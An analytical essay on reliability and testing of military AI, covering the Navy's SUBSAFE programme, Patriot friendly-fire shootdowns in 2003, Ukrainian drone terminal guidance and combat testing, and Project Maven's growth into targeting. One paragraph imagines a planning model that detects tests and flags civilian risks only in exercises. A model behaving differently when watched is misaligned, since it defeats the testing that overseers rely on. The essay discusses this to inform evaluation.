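From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one. At the old rate it would have lost about 13, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been roughly 1 in 40,000. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, since the old average includes the primitive submarines of the First World War and later designs would probably have been safer without the program. Even if the rate had already halved by 1963, though, the chance would have been only about 1 per cent. The drop is too large to attribute to luck, although SUBSAFE may not account for all of it.

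The one loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Navy counts her separately because she was not SUBSAFE-certified, and because it believes she sank for reasons the programme would not have addressed. Her lack of certification is a fact, but it reflects poorly on the Navy, which was still operating uncertified submarines five years after Thresher sank. The claim about why she sank is the Navy's own judgement, and it protects the programme's record. According to Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

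Immediately after the sinking, the Navy limited how deep all its submarines could dive until it understood what had happened. The limit came six months after the Cuban missile crisis and took away some of the advantage of deep-diving submarines. The Navy took until December 1963 to issue its certification standard, then changed it 37 times over the next 11 years. Each new or overhauled submarine still has to pass one review before sea trials and another before unrestricted operations. SUBSAFE shows that a navy will accept delay and expense for safety during a rivalry, but not how much, because Sullivan gives no total for either.

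The programme also deteriorated for reasons unrelated to any rival. In the mid-1980s auditors found discrepancies, and a senior review group concluded that past success had led to complacency and that people were starting to treat standards as goals. The Navy made the safety office independent in 1985, more than twenty years after the loss of Thresher. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger the following January made the review more urgent.

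### Reliability as military effectiveness

SUBSAFE is not meant to make submarines better at fighting, and Sullivan calls any such gain a side benefit. Others argue that a weapon's safety and effectiveness are much the same thing, because a weapon that fails can lose a battle or kill people on its own side. Soldiers who have seen it fail may also refuse to use it.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, and that unsafe or unreliable weapons by definition don't work well. Commanders and operators whose lives depend on a weapon therefore have a strong reason to make sure it is reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he says the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already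 a key obstacle to the US military adopting it. If he is right, the military is holding back despite its rivalry with China.

People can continue to distrust a technology after its faults are fixed. Horowitz writes that people commonly expect too much of a new technology at first and then, often after accidents, trust it less than it deserves. He cites a survey in which soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones with identical capabilities. A force that fields AI too early could therefore use it later than a rival that waited longer.

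Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the founding director of Project Maven and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to CNAS's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let it use the company's language models without limits. Shanahan wrote that "everyone loses in the end", Fortune (2026) reported. In comments that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he also said that no large language model "in its current form" should be used in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. His objection carries weight because he is not hostile to military AI. Horowitz agreed that the models weren't ready, but said the Pentagon wasn't trying to build such a weapon.

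### Patriot in 2003

The Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

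That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode. The Army kept relying on it and also reduced its crews' training and experience.

Patriot shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On the night of 22 March, it destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British inquiry, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a long chain of faults:

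- Patriot's computer took the descending jet for a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world, when they should have been limited to what Iraq was known to have.
- The jet's identification device, which should have answered a coded radio query, was not working, and its crew did not know.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
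- The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it turned.

US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

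Commanders then tried to add a safeguard by having units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to ready the launchers. He meant only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Commanders had added the safeguard in a hurry, without training the crews for it, and it had made the system harder to understand.

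After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled air defence, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. This strongly supports Horowitz's argument, because the unsafe weapon killed three people and its owner then lost the use of it.

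But Patriot had also done its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The coalition had meanwhile flown about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, and the board thought Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Patriot was very reliable by most standards but still unsafe to fly near, because even an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes on average over two million observations.

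Friendly fire can happen without automation, and some recent cases show no sign that automation was involved. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air Data News cites reports that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, while New Lines Magazine considers a Kuwaiti Patriot more likely. On 4 December another American aircraft shot down an F-16, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

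### Where the demand for reliability is weak

Armed forces press hardest for reliability when failures are frequent, visible and painful for the user. Patriot's failures were too rare to create that pressure. The Defense Science Board noted that the military's main identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. This may be because a missed identification in an exercise does not kill anyone. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also gradually lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft after training mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years.

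Even after three deaths, the Army made only some of the necessary changes. It added more oversight of firing decisions and taught Patriot crews to question the system. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events didn't follow the script. He contrasts Patriot units with nuclear submarines, which he counts among the few organisations that stay alert to rare failures.

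The Navy created SUBSAFE only after it lost Thresher, although accidents had been sinking its submarines and killing its sailors for almost half a century. Wanting weapons that work was therefore not enough to make the Navy act in time. An armed force that waits for a similar disaster with AI before it acts may by then have fielded thousands of copies of the faulty software.

The user also has less reason to correct a fault that harms civilians. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, cites press reports about software that Israel used in Gaza to estimate how many civilians an attack might hit. The software counted mobile phones in the area, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. Unlike a fault in a submarine, an undercount like this does not endanger the force using the system, which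 may never learn the true number. Officers may still want to correct it for legal or moral reasons.

Escalation is a harder case, since a nuclear war would hurt everyone. Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have little reason to take risks with AI. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may be more willing to automate its warning system. It might accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack, and a false alarm would endanger its rival too. Fear of a rival could therefore reduce safety, even though both sides would want the system to work. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction.

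Horowitz worries more about the use of AI in headquarters than about drone swarms. Operators have training and procedures that discourage them from trusting software too much, but these do not necessarily apply to the senior leaders who use AI to help plan a campaign. In a Foreign Affairs article quoted by the Atlantic Council, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnik Samotin wrote that AI must be safe and reliable to be effective, but that moving too slowly was a larger risk than moving too fast.

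### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West think the military is already lowering its standards for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which armed forces have begun to use for intelligence and targeting. In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use, and engineers must then show that the system stays below that threshold. American engineers developed this approach for nuclear power during the Cold War, so rivalry with the Soviet Union did not stop the United States from setting strict limits.

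The safety integrity level, a common scale, sets how often a safety function may fail when needed. Testers must run thousands of trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets one of the stricter levels.

| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 30 |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 300 |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 3,000 |
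| 4 | 0.01 per cent | 30,000 |

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced this method with looser ones under the same names. A safety case traditionally sets out the evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Some AI companies now use the term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying that claim or specifying a use. General benchmarks aren't tied to a specific use either, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular rules. A model's score on puzzles is poor evidence of how well it translates intercepted Arabic phone calls.

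They also criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" that published few details of its testing methods. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf has separately said that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon took with four contracts for such models.

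The paper's demand for evidence about each particular use is convincing, and SUBSAFE shows that a military can meet a similar demand. The paper's explanation for why standards are falling is less convincing. It blames talk of an arms race and the companies' own interests, but gives no example of an official lowering a threshold because of China.

Horowitz, who was not replying to the paper, considers an autonomous weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons. Khlaaf and West, by contrast, reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Horowitz's test makes sense for a commander who must otherwise use a less accurate weapon, since an absolute limit could keep the worse weapon in service. But comparing averages can hide failures that happen together, as they may when many drones run the same model. The two sides are closer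 on planning and targeting advice, where both fear that people will trust a model more than its testing justifies.

Neither standard is enough for a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. An inspector can trust a pressure test because a weld holds or leaks in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But a planning model might be able to tell an exercise from a real operation by small signs, such as invented place names. It might then flag every risk to civilians in the exercise and omit some in the war. In that case, the 30,000 clean trials in the table would be evidence only of how the model behaves in trials. Testers can use real data and keep checking the model's advice after it is fielded, but they cannot be sure that they have removed every sign. The M16 also passed tests that did not match its use in combat, but an inspector could have found that problem by checking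 which powder was in the cartridges.

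## Combat as a testing ground for drone autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine has tested drones in combat since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Combat provides realistic test conditions, and an army that loses soldiers every day cannot wait for a long series of trials. Ukraine's most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. In 2025 Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

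### What jamming did to piloted drones

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and tallied what happened to its drones. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives figures for most of the outcomes below, and the last row is the remainder.

| Outcome of a sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
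| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Other failures | About 10% |

Jamming drowns out the pilot's radio signal with noise. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that Russian units place portable jammers beside valuable equipment and that each covers a radius of 200 to 300 metres. The pilot therefore loses control of the drone just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

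A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone protects its control link from jamming, but the cable can snag, and ten kilometres of it roughly doubles the drone's price. The alternative is to let software fly the last few hundred metres. Russia and Ukraine both struggled to make this work in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of cable first, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

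### How terminal guidance works

CSIS describes two Ukrainian systems, VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law. An attack with this kind of guidance goes roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies to the area by hand and looks for a target on the video. If VGI-9's display shows that jamming is drowning the signal, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through the jammed zone.
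2. After confirming a target, the pilot flips a switch to lock on, ideally from outside the range of the target's own jammer. The software draws a box around the target and takes over the controls.
3. The drone enters the jammed area and loses its link. If the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak point.
4. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. In The Fourth Law's module, a neural network also keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.
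5. The drone hits the target, though not necessarily the part the pilot would have chosen.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the software needs to work alone only briefly. The software also avoids the delay in the radio link, which can reach two or three seconds, long enough for a truck at 60 kilometres an hour to travel 33 to 50 metres. The Fourth Law's module costs only $50 to $100.

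VGI-9 can supposedly hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting that his unit had tried was "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Drones can also lose a target after locking on. The Institute for the Study of War reports that footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

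Once the drone loses its link to the operator, nobody can call off the attack. The drone also cannot use one of the two fallbacks in the Pentagon's directive, which is to request instructions from the operator.

### What was in regular use by late 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), terminal guidance spread to first-person-view (FPV) drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range attack drones in 2026. The longer-range drones fly 30 to 200 kilometres, and analysts identified 130 strikes by them on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026).

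Navigation without satellites is a separate function that gets the drone to the target area. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) explains that software matches the roads, rivers and terrain seen by the drone's camera to stored satellite pictures. Both sides now use this on long-range drones, but a drone that can navigate this way cannot necessarily attack alone. When CSIS studied Ukraine's Lyutyi, which can hit refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away, the drone flew parts of its route autonomously, but a person usually steered the final approach.

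Automatic target recognition finds and labels possible targets. CSIS reports that its average range in combat grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre. Armies were using it by 2026, though usually with a person choosing the target. On the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, the software proposes a target and the pilot confirms it. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) quotes a pilot as saying that the software could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed.

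Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. It is unclear how often Russia uses them that way.

Swarming, in which drones divide tasks among themselves, was still limited to small experiments when CSIS published its study in early 2025, and there is little sign that it had become routine by late 2026. Ground robots also lag behind aerial drones in autonomy. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore testing autonomous navigation for ground robots on a combat mission, which it calls a world first.

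### Ukraine's wartime test system

Ukraine mostly leaves operational testing to its units, which test in combat. In late 2024 James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises drone companies, told the Kyiv Independent in *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’* that there was no "gauntlet test" and that everything depended on which brigade a company spoke to.

Ukraine has shortened other approvals without abolishing them. The military registers guidance modules as separate products, in line with NATO standards, so that it can buy them in quantity and fit them to many kinds of drone. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, the HX-2 went to Ukraine in July 2025 for a qualification process that Helsing expected to finish within weeks. Ukraine also seems to have no equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of such weapons,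 and so no category to which a special review could apply.

Manufacturers work directly with drone crews. The HX-2 crew that DW visited had a support chat with Helsing and was expecting its staff at the front. Developers use small models trained on small sets of pictures, which they can retrain quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. Breaking Defense reported that they often start from a public model and retrain it on footage from the front. Brave1, a government technology cluster, connects developers with funding and with military units willing to try their products. The defence ministry also lets companies train models on selected combat data inside a protected system, so they do not need to collect all the footage themselves.

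Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can confirm on video and can exchange the points for equipment, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Army Technology (2026) reports that Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025. The scheme gives commanders a large record of what worked and gives crews a reason to choose drones that hit their targets.

Foreign companies also test drones in Ukraine, with varying rigour. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery for rockets to strike. They ordered more than 200 V-BATs. Acuna described three-day packages for about 3,800 euros that included a hotel, a driver and a unit to evaluate the drone. Most of these evaluations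 took place in a region west of Kyiv, far from the front, but a company could call its drone battle-tested after either kind of test.

### How much guidance improves the odds

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but CSIS published no flight records, and companies selling guidance have an interest in the higher number. The size of the gain also depends on the pilot, since CSIS puts the hit rate of highly skilled pilots at 30–50 per cent without autonomous navigation. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* says a Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range in 2024, but for manually flown drones in general.

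Jajcay's counts allow a rough check. If guidance had saved every drone his team lost to enemy jamming, and those drones' warheads had failed as often as the others, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would require saving only a few more drones, but reaching 80 would require preventing nearly all the other misses, unless the figure also counts hits that did not explode. So 70 per cent is plausible if guidance nearly always beats jamming, while 80 per cent looks better than a typical result.

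Even a much smaller gain would justify the cost. Jajcay put a sortie at about $500, so at a 43 per cent success rate each successful strike cost roughly $1,160. Adding a $100 module lowers that cost if the success rate rises to at least 52 per cent. At 75 per cent, each successful strike would cost $800, including the module.

Jajcay's 43 per cent hit rate overstates how useful the drones were. Most of the targets his team attacked had already been struck by another weapon, and fewer than one mission in ten achieved something that only an FPV could do. Mortar shells, one alternative, cost under $100 each. The 43 per cent also excludes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

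### Good demonstrations and bad deployments

Helsing says that its HX-2 drone hit its targets nearly 100 per cent of the time in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. At the front it hit 5 of 14, according to a Ukrainian document reported by Die Welt and summarised in Militarnyi's *WELT*. In another front-line test only a quarter of the drones launched, and three people told Bloomberg that the catapult was to blame.

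*Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Ukraine paused further orders of Helsing's drones and that some of the AI components for autonomous control were missing. Helsing rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions and said that the unit that tested the drone had asked for more than 1,000 others.

Fourteen attacks are too few to estimate a hit rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 65 per cent. But at an exercise in Lithuania in spring 2026, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets under jamming, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. If the true hit rate had been the same in both places, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may be real improvement, since the exercise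 came months after the poor results at the front.

Later reports from Ukraine are more favourable, but none has a strong source. *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* (draftidf.co.il) says soldiers in a Ukrainian state-media video put the hit rate at about 80 per cent, but a state outlet would be unlikely to broadcast a failure. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who told Janes in October 2026 that demand was growing because the HX-2 does not rely on the Starlink satellite network, which Russia was jamming near Donetsk. It also repeats Helsing's claim of a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of tests in Portugal. When DW asked Helsing in April for the hit rate at the front, the company did not answer.

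American drones had similar trouble. Russian jammers cut the links of Skydio's X2, which was built to Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The US sent Ukraine 700 Switchblade 300s, and the US Army stopped buying them about a year after they first appeared there. Ukraine's security service dropped Anduril's Altius in 2024 after the drones lost contact and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril replied that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets.

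Some companies learned from these failures. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and built a new model that resists jamming, and the company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. The American-developed Hornet is among the longer-range drones now hitting Russian supply lines, so Western origin alone does not explain why the earlier Western drones did badly.

### The case for testing in combat

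Test ranges have no enemy trying to win, and their planners might not think to include problems that crews face at the front, such as a dozen drone teams competing for a handful of frequencies or Ukrainian infantry who switch on a jammer whenever they hear a drone.

The number of flights is a second advantage. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, and few peacetime programmes could afford that many. In a month, an army that uses 200,000 drones would encounter even a one-in-10,000 fault about 20 times.

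Delay also puts drone crews at risk. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and an attack that takes two drones instead of eight exposes its crews to less return fire. Fielding an imperfect guidance module early makes sense when it costs $100 and sits on an expendable FPV drone. Unlike an early missile, the module is cheap to replace, and crews fly it every day. Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, did poorly at first, but a sergeant told DW that it hit more than half its targets near Pokrovsk after the company acted on complaints.

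This argument is weaker for faults that can be found without combat. A quarter of the FPVs that reached Jajcay's team could not take off, most often because of a faulty radio receiver or video transmitter. Workshop checks could have found these faults in minutes. Developmental testing away from the front should also catch a catapult that will not launch a drone. By skipping such tests, manufacturers left crews to find these faults at the risk of their lives.

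### What the combat record leaves out

The points scheme rewards confirmed hits, so crews have good reason to save video of a successful strike. They have much less reason to report a drone that locked on to the wrong vehicle, and they may not know that it did. Terminal guidance steers the drone in the last seconds of an attack, which are the hardest for crews to observe. If jamming cuts the video along with the controls, the pilot cannot see how the attack ends unless another drone is watching.

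The record also favours products and units that did well. A brigade that gives up on a drone stops producing data about it, so the data and promotional videos come mostly from brigades that like the drone and keep flying it. Helsing's HF-1 hit more than half its targets for one unit, but in November 2025 about 40 per cent of the HF-1s shipped to Ukraine were still in storage, according to a German defence ministry presentation described by Kyiv Post. A buyer cannot tell from the hit rate why those drones stayed in storage.

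Even an accurate combat record covers only the present enemy, terrain and equipment. In November 2026, renewed speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service that Ukrainian crews use to intercept Russian drones, reportedly caused every mission that depended on it to fail within three days, according to Kryzhanivska. Earlier restrictions had also caused communication problems. A drone's record from weeks of full service doesn't show how it will perform when the service is restricted or lost, but a planned test can cut the service to find out.

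It is also hard to tell how much the software contributes to results. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst thinks that Ukraine's recent gains come partly from better drones but much more from better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery.

Combat testing can also endanger civilians. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia's recent daytime raids with jet-powered drones are less effective than its night raids, and that analysts see them as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If the analysts are right, Russia is testing these systems against Ukrainian air defences over areas where people live.

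### Civilians and friendly troops

Neither side publishes how many people guided drones have hit by mistake. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian first-person-view (FPV) drones have struck civilians in southern Ukraine so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and that a UN inquiry concluded it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Those pilots could see their targets on live video, so the strikes were deliberate and provide little evidence about errors in autonomy. But they make such errors harder to find, because an investigator looking at a wrecked car would first suspect the pilot.

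Target recognition puts civilians at risk because software can identify a vehicle correctly without showing who is inside. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, was trained on public images to recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, artillery and infantry. Armies use ordinary vans to carry supplies, so for now a pilot usually has to judge who is in a van, from poor video and often in a hurry. In occupied territory those people may well be Ukrainian, which gives Ukraine a stronger reason to avoid mistakes than an army fighting abroad would have, but does not give it a way to count them.

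Information about friendly troops is equally scarce. Soldiers jam any drone they hear because they cannot tell whose it is, and software would have the same difficulty distinguishing two armies that use similar vehicles. Ukraine's known losses to its own side are mostly drones that its jammers brought down, which is a financial loss. There is no public evidence that guided drones often hit Ukrainian troops, but a system that gives points for hits and has no comparable reporting of mistakes would be unlikely to reveal it if they did.

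### Armies that are not at war

Drone skills learned in Ukraine transfer to other settings. In spring 2026 Ukrainian drone operators defeated an American armoured brigade in an exercise so quickly that the organisers had to send "destroyed" vehicles back in as fresh units, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Meduza's *WSJ* (2026). The Americans had standard jamming and counter-drone equipment, but the Ukrainian crews had years of experience, which an army cannot get by buying drones.

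Combat data from Ukraine are less useful in other theatres. Training a model to recognise Russian trucks in the Donbas does not prepare it to recognise ships in the Pacific, where the jamming would also be different. CSIS advises countries without such combat data to start collecting their own long before they need them.

Peacetime also leaves more room for testing, because a German brigade takes no combat losses while it waits for a drone. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that two German attack drones passed live-fire trials in November before any had reached the troops. Germany could also read what Ukrainian crews had said about the HX-2, so it had evidence from both trials and combat without risking its own soldiers at the front.

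The American military, which has also had trouble adopting such drones, could copy Ukraine's quick purchases more easily than its daily use of them in combat. Steckler recommends that the military invest in better test environments and in teams that attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Without these, an army that skips range testing to field drones early and then leaves them in a warehouse will not discover their faults until its soldiers use them in a war.

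## Project Maven

In 2017, almost five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon also decided to field AI early and improve it in combat. Project Maven began as software that found objects in drone video. By 2026, American forces were using it to help choose thousands of targets in Iran.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the project in a memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He wanted the Department of Defense to adopt AI faster to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about Maven in 2026, says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Pentagon was most worried about China.

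The memo's first task, however, came from the war against Islamic State, in which drones filmed far more than anyone could watch. Manson describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project, as saying "We are in an AI arms race", but his examples were technology companies competing with each other. Rivalry with China helps explain why the Pentagon wanted AI, but the Pentagon started with this task because so much video went unwatched.

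### Eight months to the field

Before Maven, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem in which lives weren't at stake and occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous, according to Allen (2017). Drone video fitted this description well, because little is lost if software misses a car in footage that nobody would have watched anyway.

The team began with six people, none of them AI experts. Workers labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and Cukor's first list had 38 classes of object. The software drew a box around an object, named it and tracked it, and a separate Navy and Marine Corps program located it on a map. Cukor hoped that each analyst would eventually be able to do two or three times as much work. Analysts tried early versions while the team was still labelling images and building its computers, so Maven was another case of concurrency.

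Intelligence analysts first used the software on real missions in early December 2017, about eight months after the memo and six months after the money arrived. A few days into the trial, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team updated it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 per cent.

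Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said the new location had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, as well as unfamiliar animals. The best reason for fielding early was that more tests on the old videos would not have revealed the problem. But the team chose that timing because it had promised to reach combat by the end of the year.

Accounts of this first deployment differ. Allen, writing that same month, called Maven's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from its users. In her book, Manson reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, as Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections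 were wrong. Manson's account deserves more weight than praise from the first few weeks because she interviewed hundreds of people and had years of hindsight.

The failure in Somalia did little harm because the operators could go back to watching the video themselves. The failure also supports Michael Horowitz's argument that soldiers will not use a system they don't trust.

### From drone video to targeting

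By the end of 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites. Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Cukor wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, get its coordinates and attack it. He took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System.

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began trying the system for targeting. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test in North Carolina that summer in which software scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as the target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

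The original case for early fielding no longer applied. A false detection in drone video had wasted an analyst's time, but an error could now lead to a strike on the wrong object if soldiers didn't notice it. The Army tested the new use in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers released improvements about every 90 days, in time for the next exercise. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it.

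Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system could match a celebrated targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures efficiency, which the corps' commander also used to judge the project. It doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an operator can now go from a picture to a strike without leaving the program:

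1. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data onto one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes.
3. The operator selects one, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it by time, distance and fuel.
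4. The operator orders the strike, then watches the result.

Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, though the Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. Manson says the language models speed up the decisions that follow after image recognition finds targets. They can search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also have the system rank targets by importance, then draw up a new list from damage reports after a strike. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but no published test supports either number.

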